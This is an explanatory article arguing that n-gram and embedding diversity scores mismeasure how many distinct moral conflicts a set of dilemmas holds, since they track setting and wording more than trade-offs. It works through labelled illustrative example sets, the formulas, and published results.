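# Why embedding dispersion and n-gram overlap misreport the variety of moral conflicts

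## What makes two moral conflicts the same or different?

A moral dilemma is a short story that ends in a choice, with a moral reason on each side. Psychologists have long used such stories to learn which reasons people prioritize. In the best-known one, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five railway workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Researchers now also give dilemmas to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often use such models to write the dilemmas, thousands at a time.

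Researchers who generate thousands of moral dilemmas need to check that they haven't generated the same one repeatedly. They often do this by scoring how much the texts differ. N-gram overlap is the share of short word sequences that the texts have in common. Embedding dispersion uses a trained model that assigns each text a list of numbers, placing texts it treats as similar close together, and measures how widely the set spreads. Both scores depend mainly on topic and phrasing. They can therefore make several versions of one conflict look like several conflicts (overcounting), or make different conflicts look like one because their texts are nearly the same (undercounting). Recognising either error requires an account of when two dilemmas pose the same conflict.

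### Why language models write dilemmas

Most of these sets exist to find out how a model ranks values. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write dilemmas from everyday life and kept 1,360 of them. Each dilemma offers two actions, and each action has its own list of values. When a tested model picks an action, that action's values count as selected and the other action's values count as neglected. The model's preference for a value is the number of times it was selected minus the number of times it was neglected, over the whole set.

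A questionnaire would be easier to run than a set of dilemmas, but it gives different results. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard 40-item values questionnaire and then a series of dilemmas. When the choice was concrete, benevolence and tradition gained in relative priority in all ten models, and conformity lost in nine. This is unsurprising, since a respondent can approve of a value on a questionnaire without having to give up another.

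Researchers use language models to write moral dilemmas because the other sources are small or messy. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, contrast the vignettes of experimental psychology, which are carefully controlled but few, with the large collections that researchers scrape from the internet or crowdsource, which are uneven in quality. A model can follow a plan and still write dilemmas in bulk. In one of the largest efforts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and used them to produce over 410,000 user requests in which two values conflict. Among other things, they used these requests to compare the priorities of twelve models.

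A large set of dilemmas does not necessarily support a ranking of values. To order ten values, a set has to link all ten through comparisons, which takes at least nine different pairs. One pair repeated a thousand times orders two values and leaves the other eight unranked. A strong preference on one pair also does not predict a strong preference on another. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, tested models on 1,730 model-written dilemmas covering four pairs of values. On the dilemmas where a model gave the same answer under four phrasings of the question, the models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, long-term over short-term benefits 84%, the community over the individual 72%, and mercy over justice 68%. A researcher with only the truth-and-loyalty dilemmas would have concluded that these models have very firm priorities, which is wrong for mercy and justice.

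Repeating one trade-off in new surroundings is a fair check on how steady a model's preference is, though it adds no new preference to the model's ranking of outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared how models rank 50 outcomes in five deployment contexts, a notion related to the setting of a story but looser. The rankings correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts, but 21.9% of the 2,500 comparisons of a single outcome between two contexts showed a statistically significant difference.

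### The parts of a dilemma

*Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) describes a dilemma as a story that sets two moral reasons against each other, such as a duty to help people and a duty not to kill anyone. For counting, it helps to define a *moral conflict* slightly more strictly, as a situation in which two or more values or duties each favour a different option and the person cannot satisfy them all. The *trade-off* is what the person gives up and what they gain in return.

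In one dilemma from Chiu and colleagues, you are a guest at a friend's house, and the friend has put a lot of effort into cooking a dish you dislike. You must decide whether to force yourself to eat it. The dinner party is the *setting*, which includes the place, occupations, names and objects. All of these could change without changing the trade-off. The options are eating and declining, and the opposed values are care for the friend and honesty about your own taste. The friend's effort is a *decisive detail*, a fact that changes which values conflict, how heavily they weigh, or whether there is a conflict at all. If the friend had served a frozen meal instead, the conflict would be much weaker.

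Consent, promises and kinship are decisive in many stories. So are the number of people at risk, the probability of harm, whether the person acts or lets something happen, and whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it. Psychologists have tested several of these factors by changing one and keeping the rest the same. In one variant of the trolley problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. People are much more reluctant to do this than to divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, though both actions save five lives and end one.

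Christensen and colleagues built a set of 46 dilemmas that all pose the same trade-off, killing a person to save a larger number. The dilemmas differ in four factors: how directly the agent does the harm, whether the agent benefits, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the harm is intentional. All four affected people's judgements. *MoCa* (2023), which compares human and language-model judgements, uses a largely similar list of factors.

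The experiment by Fränken and colleagues shows that a small change in a story's text can change how people judge it. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of a place they love. One version says this loss would not happen without the renovation, and another says it would happen anyway because of a city mandate. A hundred people rated stories drawn from ten scenarios with mild harms. They found the action less permissible when the harm was avoidable (an estimated difference of 0.24 on the rating scale) and slightly less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect (0.09). The researchers also predicted a difference between acting and failing to act, but found no clear effect. A philosopher might still insist that this distinction matters, but anyone listing decisive details should know that some entries rest more on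 argument than on measured judgements.

It can also be hard to tell whether a detail is morally relevant or just part of the setting. In an older dilemma about a nuclear reactor, readers had to decide whether to push the plant's foreman into the fuel rods to save a city. The text mentioned in passing that the plant was suspected of neglecting safety. Christensen and colleagues cut this remark because it makes the foreman look partly to blame, and they reasoned that readers would sacrifice him more easily than an innocent stranger.

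### Two example sets

The following two sets are made up for illustration. Each has three texts of 18 words. Set A has three settings and one trade-off, loyalty to a friend against the safety of others:

- **A1:** "A nurse learns her best friend altered medication charts. Reporting him protects patients but ends his hospital career."
- **A2:** "On a trawler, one deckhand discovers an old shipmate faking safety checks; exposure would cost that comrade everything."
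- **A3:** "Two violinists grew up together; one forged their hall's fire certificates, and telling inspectors would ruin her career."

Set B has one setting and three trade-offs. Each text begins "Taking the last boat would let Ana rescue five strangers from the flood." The endings differ:

- **B1:** "Its owner has refused permission."
- **B2:** "Her own son would drown."
- **B3:** "She promised her captain otherwise."

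Almost every noun changes between the texts of set A, but they all describe the same problem, in which someone can protect other people only by ruining a friend. In set B, the first thirteen of the eighteen words are identical and contain no conflict, since rescuing five people from a flood is simply a good thing to do. The last five words give the reason against the rescue, which is an owner's right to refuse, a mother's duty to her child, or Ana's own promise.

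Researchers build sets of both kinds on purpose. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's values, used three Reddit posts so that participants could face the same conflict in a new story at each stage. One person has been offered a better job in another city, but their partner likes their current city. An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a tenancy two hours away.

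In all three posts, personal aims conflict with obligations to others, so on that description they are a real-life set A. On a more detailed description they differ, because a stepfather's pride and a disabled sibling's care are very different things to give up. "The same conflict" therefore always means the same at some level of description, and choosing that level is a separate problem. The stories by Fränken and colleagues are closer to set B. Each of their 50 scenarios comes in eight versions, with the same architect and the same park throughout.

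### What a decisive detail does to a conflict

Some details change which values conflict. Replacing the ending of B1 with that of B3 removes respect for property from the story and adds promise-keeping. Other details change only the weight of the values. If the boat could reach only one stranger, Ana would still have to weigh a life against her promise, but she would have less reason to break it. Still other details remove the conflict. If the owner agrees to lend the boat, or the captain releases Ana from her promise, the rescue no longer conflicts with another value.

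Moral philosophers have a vocabulary for how circumstances affect reasons, much of it from Jonathan Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains it with the example of a funny remark. A receptive audience *enables* the humour to be a reason for making the remark. An unduly sombre mood *intensifies* that reason, and other circumstances can *attenuate* it. If the remark is also offensive, this may *defeat* the reason, so that the humour no longer counts in favour of making the remark at all.

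A defeated reason differs from an outweighed one, and the difference matters for dilemma sets. Suppose Ana breaks her promise to save five people. The promise is outweighed but still counts, and she may owe the captain an explanation. The philosopher W. D. Ross called such duties "prima facie duties", which always carry some weight but can be outweighed by a more important one. If the captain has released Ana from her promise, it is defeated and carries no weight. She should take the boat in both stories, but only the first is a dilemma.

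The effect of a detail can also depend on the reader's moral theory. For someone who cares only about outcomes, the city mandate in Noor's story removes the conflict, because the residents lose their park whatever she does. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to deprive people of things will still see an objection, though a weaker one. Similarly, Christensen and colleagues point out that saving more people should make the sacrifice easier on a utilitarian view but make no difference on a purely deontological one, where the duty not to kill holds regardless.

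Philosophers also disagree about whether enablers and defeaters are separate from reasons. Some count them as part of the reason, so that "she promised and he has not released her" is a single reason. The disagreement matters little for comparing dilemmas, because both sides treat a binding promise and a released one as different cases.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Once every dilemma in a set has a label for its conflict, we still need to decide what would make the set diverse. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) found that fields as far apart as ecology and energy policy use "diversity" to mean some mixture of three properties. *Variety* is the number of types, *balance* is how evenly the items are spread across the types, and *disparity* is how different the types are from one another.

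None of these is enough on its own. A community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may well be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

If each distinct conflict counts as a type, set A has a variety of one, so balance does not apply. Set B has a variety of three, perfectly balanced. Its disparity is modest because all three conflicts have the rescue of five strangers on one side.

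A published set can have far fewer value pairs than items. The 1,440 questions of Zhang, Xiao and colleagues rest on 12 pairs of opposed values, with 120 questions per pair, so the set's variety is 12 and its balance is even. *Geometry of Values* (2026) describes a set with 4,000 dilemmas for each pair of values, spread over 20 hand-written scenarios from family life, healthcare, work and other areas. The scenarios were chosen to ensure diversity, and they do vary the setting, but each block of 4,000 has a variety of one at the level of value pairs. This suits the purpose of teaching a model a stance on that pair.

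A less obvious mistake is to balance a set of dilemmas on the wrong property. Chiu and colleagues sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, but the values involved were still unevenly distributed. When they sorted the values by Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half. *D2VBench* (2026) comes closer to balancing the right property with a uniform spread over 158 value concepts, which it contrasts with "mere variants of a few core dilemmas". But a conflict has two sides, and 158 concepts allow 12,403 pairs. A set could start equally often from every concept and still pair most of them with the same few others.

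Disparity is the awkward one, because what counts as a type depends on it. Stirling's example is renewable energy, which is one category in some tallies and several in others, such as wind, solar and tidal. Values can also be grouped coarsely or finely. The 3,307 values that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues drew on allow about 5.5 million pairs, while the 26 categories at a higher level of the same hierarchy allow 325. A researcher who reports the number of conflicts in a set has therefore already judged which differences are large enough to matter.

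Many researchers never decide which differences between texts count. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, observe that people call text datasets diverse without specifying in which respect, and that variety, balance and disparity only apply once someone has decided how to map texts to categories. The categories may come from labels in the data or from clustering. Researchers can also skip the decision and treat every text as its own category. Sets A and B then both have a variety of three and perfect balance, so they can differ only in disparity, the distance between texts.

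## How do n-gram and embedding scores measure variety?

Researchers can measure how different texts are by comparing their wording or their embeddings. Sets A and B are a good test of both methods.

### N-gram scores

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The phrase "the last boat" contains two bigrams (n = 2), "the last" and "last boat". *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a set divided by the total number:

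$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used distinct-1 and distinct-2 to study chatbots that answered almost any message with something like "I don't know". They divided the number of distinct n-grams by the number of words. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, divide by the total number of n-grams instead, which is tidier because a set with no repeated n-grams scores exactly 1.

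Each text in sets A and B has 18 words and therefore 17 bigrams, which makes 51 per set. (This count ignores punctuation and capital letters, and leaves out bigrams that span two texts.) In set A all 51 are different, so distinct-2 is 51/51 = 1.00. The three texts in set B share an opening sentence about the flood, so they have 12 bigrams in common. Each ending adds five new ones, including the bigram that joins "flood" to the next word. Set B therefore has 12 + 3 × 5 = 27 different bigrams, and its distinct-2 is 27/51 = 0.53.

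Li and colleagues had already noticed that adding a second technique for diversifying the chatbot's answers increased the variety of wording but not of meaning. They gave the example of "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", which have no bigram in common, so distinct-2 counts them as entirely different.

*Self-BLEU* compares each text with all the others. It builds on BLEU, a score that researchers designed for grading machine translations against human ones. For each length n from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share $p_n$ of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference text. It then combines the four shares, with a penalty BP for candidates that are too short:

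$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned this into a measure of diversity by treating each generated text as the candidate and the rest of the set as the references. They wanted to detect mode collapse, a fault in which a text generator produces the same few sentences again and again. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes the definition as a formula, where S is the set and s is one of its texts:

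$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\, S \setminus \{s\})$$

A high Self-BLEU means a repetitive set. In text B1, 13 of the 18 words also occur in B2 or B3, as do 12 of the 17 bigrams, 11 of the 16 trigrams and 10 of the 15 four-word sequences. This gives B1 a BLEU of 0.70. B2 and B3 score 0.71 because both contain "her", and the average for set B is 0.70. In set A no two texts have a bigram in common, so $p_2$ and therefore Self-BLEU are zero.

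The third common score, the *compression ratio*, is the size of all the texts joined together divided by their size after compression:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{size of the joined texts}}{\text{size after compression}}$$

The usual compression program is gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its previous occurrence. The second and third copies of the flood sentence would therefore take up almost no space, and set B would compress better than set A. With this formula, a high ratio means redundancy. Some researchers invert the fraction, so that a low ratio means redundancy, as in *SPA* (2026), a study of how to teach a language model new facts. Published ratios are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version.

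Gzip also looks back only about 32,000 characters. If each dilemma is 600 characters long, it can find repetition among roughly 50 neighbouring dilemmas, but not between the first and the thousandth. Reordering the same set can therefore change its score.

Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared these scores and several others on news articles and summaries. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the other n-gram scores, and it is much faster to compute than Self-BLEU, which compares every text with every other. They recommend reporting compression ratios, the repetition of long n-grams and Self-BLEU together, because these correlate only weakly with one another. But they point out that all the scores are based on repeated n-grams. A dilemma set that does well on all of them has little repeated wording but may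 still contain only one trade-off, as set A does. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, likewise note that distinct-n and Self-BLEU can miss a loss of diversity when different words express the same idea.

Text length also distorts most n-gram scores, though it affects Self-BLEU less. Shaib and colleagues found a compression ratio of 2.62 for a sample of full news articles, which averaged 452 words, and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. The shorter texts look more diverse, although the same journalists wrote both. One remedy is to cut all texts to the same length, and *SPA* cuts its texts to exactly 100 words. This is risky for dilemmas, where the decisive detail often comes last. Cutting the texts of set B to 13 words would make them identical and remove all three conflicts.

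### How a model turns a text into a vector

A sentence embedding is meant to get past the wording. An embedding model, or *encoder*, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These vectors depend on context, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". Finally the encoder *pools* the token vectors into one. The simplest way is to average them. If the text has T tokens with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, its embedding is

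$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Other encoders use the vector of a single token, often the last. Either way, the embedding has a fixed length, however long the text is. MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular encoder, produces 384 numbers per text. Encoders also have a maximum input length and cut off any text beyond it, as Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) note in *emb-diversity*, which describes a software package for embedding-based scores. If a dilemma exceeds that limit, its last sentences may have no effect on its embedding.

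The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert\, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Which texts end up close together depends on how developers train the encoder. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, a sentence and another that follows from it, or a question and its answer. Training then proceeds in batches of N pairs. For each text $i$, with partner $i^+$, a common method is to minimise the loss

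$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(e_i, e_{i^+})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(e_i, e_{j^+})/\tau)}$$

where τ is a small constant. The fraction is the probability that the encoder would pick the right partner out of the N candidates in the batch. Each training step increases this probability by moving the text closer to its partner and further from the other candidates.

Those other candidates are mostly about different topics. Suppose one pair in a batch of 100 is a question about borrowing a boat in an emergency and its answer, while the other 99 pairs are about subjects such as tax returns, bread and football. Recognising the topic is enough to find the right answer. As an illustration, if the right answer has a cosine of 0.7 with the question, the 99 others each have a cosine of 0.1, and τ is 0.05, then the loss is about 0.0006. Representing the question more precisely can barely reduce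 the loss further.

The loss would be very different if the batch also included an answer about boats and emergencies that dealt with a different moral problem. If that answer's cosine with the question were 0.68, the loss would be about 0.51, and training would push the encoder to separate the two problems. Random batches rarely contain such similar answers. Developers sometimes add hard examples, including contradictions, which can teach an encoder to separate "the owner has refused" from "the owner has agreed". But the endings of B1 and B2, a refusal by the owner and the death of a son, differ in the value that opposes the rescue and don't contradict each other. Paraphrase and question-and-answer data don't label that difference.

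The texts of set A have the opposite problem. The nurse and the deckhand face the same trade-off, but neither text paraphrases, follows from or answers the other, so nobody would have labelled them as a pair. If both appeared in one batch, each with its own partner, training would push their embeddings apart.

Embeddings can still contain some information about trade-offs, because words like "promised" or "betrayed" help match a text to its partner and so affect its vector. But training rewards the encoder for representing a trade-off only as far as this helps match the pairs, and the topic is usually enough to match them.

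### From vectors to a score

The most common summary of a set's embeddings is the *mean pairwise cosine distance*. The distance between two texts is one minus their cosine similarity, and the score is the average over all pairs in a set of n texts:

$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

Some researchers also call it "Remote-Clique", a name that others use for the sum of the distances. Su and colleagues found several such confusions in the literature they surveyed, so you can't always tell from a score's name what someone computed.

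An average over all pairs is a poor detector of duplicates. Imagine 1,000 dilemmas, all at a distance of 0.8 from one another. Now replace half of them with exact copies of the other half. Only 500 of the 499,500 pairs are duplicates, so the mean distance falls from 0.8 to 0.7992, although half of the set is redundant. *Nearest-neighbour similarity* avoids this problem by comparing each text only with the one most similar to it:

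$$\text{NNS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

In the example it would rise from 0.2 to 1. Some papers report one minus this similarity and call it Chamfer distance.

The mean distance also becomes less sensitive to added variety as a set becomes more diverse. If a large set consists of m equally common groups, with identical texts within each group and completely dissimilar texts between groups, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. Doubling the number of groups from 2 to 4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

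Friedman and Dieng designed the *Vendi Score* to behave more like a count. It starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every text to every other, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ gives n numbers that add up to 1. Roughly speaking, they describe how the set divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

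$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If all are completely dissimilar, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. In the example with m groups, the score is m. Ecologists call this kind of quantity an effective number and use it to count species while accounting for how common each one is.

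With real embeddings, the Vendi Score is harder to read as a count. In one demonstration of *emb-diversity*, Su and colleagues divided recordings of 327 sentences among two, three, four or five speakers and used an encoder that represents the speaker's voice. The Vendi Scores were 12.6, 20.7, 24.8 and 26.5. They rose with the number of speakers but were far larger than that number, because recordings of the same person also differ from one another. The mean distance rose by less with each added speaker, from 0.640 to 0.774, 0.805 and 0.817. A Vendi Score of 90 for a set of dilemmas therefore doesn't mean that the set has 90 conflicts, even if the encoder were representing the moral conflict in each dilemma.

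### Scoring sets A and B

Suppose the embeddings of any two texts in set A have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and those of any two texts in set B have a similarity of 0.9. These illustrative values reflect how much wording the texts in each set share and do not come from an encoder.

The mean distance is then 0.8 for set A and 0.1 for set B. For the Vendi Score, the eigenvalues for set A are 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267. Their entropy is 1.061, so the score is $e^{1.061}$, or 2.89. For set B the eigenvalues are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, which gives an entropy of 0.291 and a score of 1.34.

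| Score | More varied means | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | higher | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Self-BLEU | lower | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Mean pairwise distance (assumed cosines) | higher | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Nearest-neighbour similarity (assumed cosines) | lower | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Vendi Score (assumed cosines) | higher | 2.89 | 1.34 |
| Number of trade-offs | higher | 1 | 3 |

Every score ranks the sets in the wrong order. The Vendi Score counts nearly three effective items in set A and just over one in set B, almost exactly the reverse of how many trade-offs each contains.

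The order of the two sets doesn't depend on the exact cosines. With three equally similar texts, the mean distance and the Vendi Score both fall as the cosine rises, so set A scores higher whenever its texts are less similar than those of set B. Word-count vectors are cruder but require no assumptions, and they give an average cosine of 0.09 in set A and 0.77 in set B. A trained encoder should place the texts of set A closer together than this, since "friend", "shipmate" and "comrade" are related in meaning. But it would reverse the order only if it placed the texts about a nurse, a deckhand and two violinists closer together than three texts that begin with the same thirteen words.

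The Vendi formula doesn't cause the misreporting. Friedman and Dieng let users choose the similarity function, which could compare records of the conflicts instead of embeddings.

### How well the scores track variety in general

The example sets are tiny and contrived, so embedding scores might do better on large amounts of ordinary text. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding scores with a benchmark called EmbDivBench. For each of the three properties introduced earlier (variety, balance and disparity), they built a series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only that property changed. A good score should rank the five datasets in order of that property. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relation, and averaged it over five versions of each series.

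They ran the test on two kinds of data. The first was a set of simulated points scattered around known centres in a 384-dimensional space. The second was a set of English Wikipedia sentences embedded with MiniLM, where a sentence's category was the topic of its article, such as anthropology or materials science. To change variety, they increased the number of topics from 10 to 50. To change balance, they went from equal shares to one topic supplying half of the sentences. To change disparity, they kept 50 topics but drew them from between 10 and 50 broader domains.

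On the simulated data, six scores averaged at least 0.9 on all three properties, including the mean distance and the Vendi Score. No score did so on the Wikipedia data. The mean distance did especially badly. Its average correlation fell by about half, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. This may be partly due to the flattening described above. When a dataset already has dozens of topics, adding more hardly changes the average, so a little noise can change how datasets rank. The Wikipedia data are noisy. In a sample of 750 sentences, 17.9% did not support their assigned topic. For example, a sentence about an engineer's studies in Dresden was filed under prisons.

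The best overall result on Wikipedia was an average of 0.88 for *Graph Entropy*, compared with 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Graph Entropy takes one text's distances to all the others, divides them by their total so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the resulting shares. It then adds up these entropies over all the texts:

$$\text{GE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij} \log f_{ij}, \qquad f_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k} d_{ik}}$$

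where $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between texts i and j. The score is high when every text is about equally far from all the others.

Graph Entropy gives sets A and B the same score. Dividing by the total removes the overall scale of the distances. With the assumed cosines, each text has two neighbours at equal distances, so the shares are one half each in both sets, and both sets score 3 log 2, or 2.08. This is better than ranking them in the wrong order, but it does not reflect that one set has three times as many trade-offs as the other.

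The differences between real datasets also tend to be small. For 1,000 texts, the maximum score is about 6,907. Using the *emb-diversity* package, Su and colleagues scored 1,000 lines of news at 6,898 and the same number from YouTube at 6,903, though the samples' Vendi Scores were 90 and 193.

The ranking of scores also depends on the property and the encoder. None of the 21 scores responded to one property alone, so a higher value could mean that a set has gained new categories or only a more even spread. Disparity was the hardest property to track. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 using MiniLM but only 0.50 using a larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For variety, Su and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour distance or the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the texts.

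For moral dilemmas, the main limitation of EmbDivBench is that its ground truth is topic. Su and colleagues used topic as a stand-in for meaning because labelling the meaning of individual sentences is difficult and often ambiguous. This is sensible for a general benchmark, but it rewards a score for ranking set A above set B, because a hospital, a trawler and a concert hall are more varied topics than one flood. Even a correlation of 1.0 on the Wikipedia data would therefore not show that a score can count conflicts, and it would be a reason to expect overcounting in any set that repeats one trade-off in many settings.

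### The choice of encoder

All of these scores are computed from the encoder's vectors, so they can only measure the kind of similarity that the encoder represents. Su and colleagues showed this by repeating the Wikipedia test with the same sentences and formulas, but with an encoder trained to represent writing style. As they expected, the scores then failed to track variety of meaning.

The choice of encoder can determine whether language models appear to write about as diversely as people. In the *emb-diversity* paper, Su and colleagues compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models, all written in response to the same set of questions. With an encoder for meaning, the two groups were almost equally diverse. The mean distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the models' essays, and the Vendi Scores were 89.0 and 83.8. With an encoder for style, the models' essays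 were much more uniform. The mean distance was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the models', and the Vendi Scores were 3.3 and 1.57.

Both conclusions can be true, since they concern different properties of the essays. But the near tie in meaning is less informative than it looks, because both groups answered the same questions and so covered the same topics by design. If the encoder responds mainly to topic, the two scores would be close even if the people had argued for many different positions on each question and the models had always argued for one.

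## Why does one trade-off in many settings look like many conflicts?

When a writer moves a dilemma to a new setting, most of the words change but the trade-off stays the same. In set A, a nurse, a deckhand and a violinist each learn that a friend has faked safety records, and their three stories score as very different texts.

### How a new setting moves the scores

Apart from small words such as "one" and "would", the only word that occurs in more than one text of set A is "career". The parts of the conflict nevertheless correspond:

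| Part of the conflict | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bond | "best friend" | "old shipmate" | "grew up together" |
| The wrongdoing | "altered medication charts" | "faking safety checks" | "forged their hall's fire certificates" |
| The people at risk | "patients" | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| The cost of reporting | "ends his hospital career" | "would cost that comrade everything" | "would ruin her career" |

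Changing the occupation in a scenario also changes the workplace, the kind of record someone could falsify and the kind of person they could endanger, so most of the other nouns and verbs change too.

Much less of the text is about the trade-off. None of the texts contains the word "loyalty", and two never mention the people whom a report would protect. Readers have to infer that faked safety checks could drown a crew, and that reporting the friend would both protect other people and ruin the friend. The only marker of this opposition is the word "but" in A1 and a semicolon in A2.

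A simple model shows what this does to an embedding. Suppose an encoder averages its token vectors, and a share p of the tokens expresses the trade-off while the rest describe the setting. If t is the average vector of the trade-off tokens and s is the average vector of the setting tokens, the embedding is

$$e = p\,t + (1-p)\,s$$

To keep the arithmetic easy, let s and t have length 1 and be at right angles, and let unrelated settings be at right angles to each other too. Two texts with the same trade-off and unrelated settings then have the cosine similarity

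$$\cos = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

If a third of each text expresses the trade-off, two texts with the same trade-off and unrelated settings have a cosine of 0.2, the value assumed for set A earlier. Two texts with the same setting and unrelated trade-offs would have a cosine of 0.8. The trade-off would affect the similarity more than the setting only if it took up more than half of each text.

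In a real encoder, a token's vector depends on its context, so the vector for "altered" may well carry some trace of the friendship and the patients. But as explained in the previous section, training puts little pressure on the encoder to strengthen that trace when the topic is enough to match a text to its partner.

The error grows with the size of the set. If every pair of texts has a cosine similarity of 0.2, then 100 versions of one dilemma have a Vendi Score of 63, and 1,000 versions have a score of 412. In practice the score would rise more slowly, because nobody can find 1,000 unrelated settings, but each new kind of workplace would still raise it even though the set contains only one conflict.

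The amount of overcounting also depends on how the dilemmas are written. Some name the values in conflict, for example by ending with a nurse who is "torn between loyalty and her patients' safety". If every version ends that way, the versions share more text and the overcounting should be milder. Long descriptions of the scene have the opposite effect because they reduce p.

### Objects and relations

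Psychologists who study analogy have terms for what stays the same in set A. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) describes a situation as a system of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An attribute applies to one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A *higher-order* relation connects relations to each other, as in "the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve".

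On this theory, people interpret an analogy by matching up the objects, discarding their attributes and trying to keep the relations between them. When an atom is compared to the solar system, people infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is more massive and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because it helps explain which object revolves around which.

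Gentner uses this distinction to separate several kinds of comparison. Two situations are *literally similar* if they share both attributes and relations, as two solar systems do. They are *analogous* if they share relations but few attributes. They match in *mere appearance* if they share attributes but not relations, as when a sunflower looks like the sun.

The texts of set A are analogous. Call the person who must decide x, the friend y and the people at risk z. All three texts then have the same structure:

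- FRIEND(x, y)
- PROTECTS[REPORTS(x, y), z]
- RUINS[REPORTS(x, y), y]

The last two lines express the trade-off. Both are higher-order relations that contain the same act. Replacing the nurse, her friend and the patients with people on a trawler changes what x, y and z stand for but not the structure. In set B, Ana, the boat, the flood and the five strangers all stay, but the relation that opposes the rescue changes.

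Gentner developed the theory partly in response to the idea that two things are similar to the extent that their features overlap. She accepted this for literal similarity but argued that it fails for analogy. In her example, the analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. All that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

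Like the overlap approach, cosine similarity doesn't set attributes aside. It multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. An encoder could in principle produce vectors that reflect only the relations, but it would have to be trained to do so.

### The fortress and the tumour

People also overlook a shared structure when the setting changes. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave participants a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

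Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that a small group can pass and an army can't. The general divides his army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time. Although the story is about soldiers, it contains everything needed to solve the doctor's problem.

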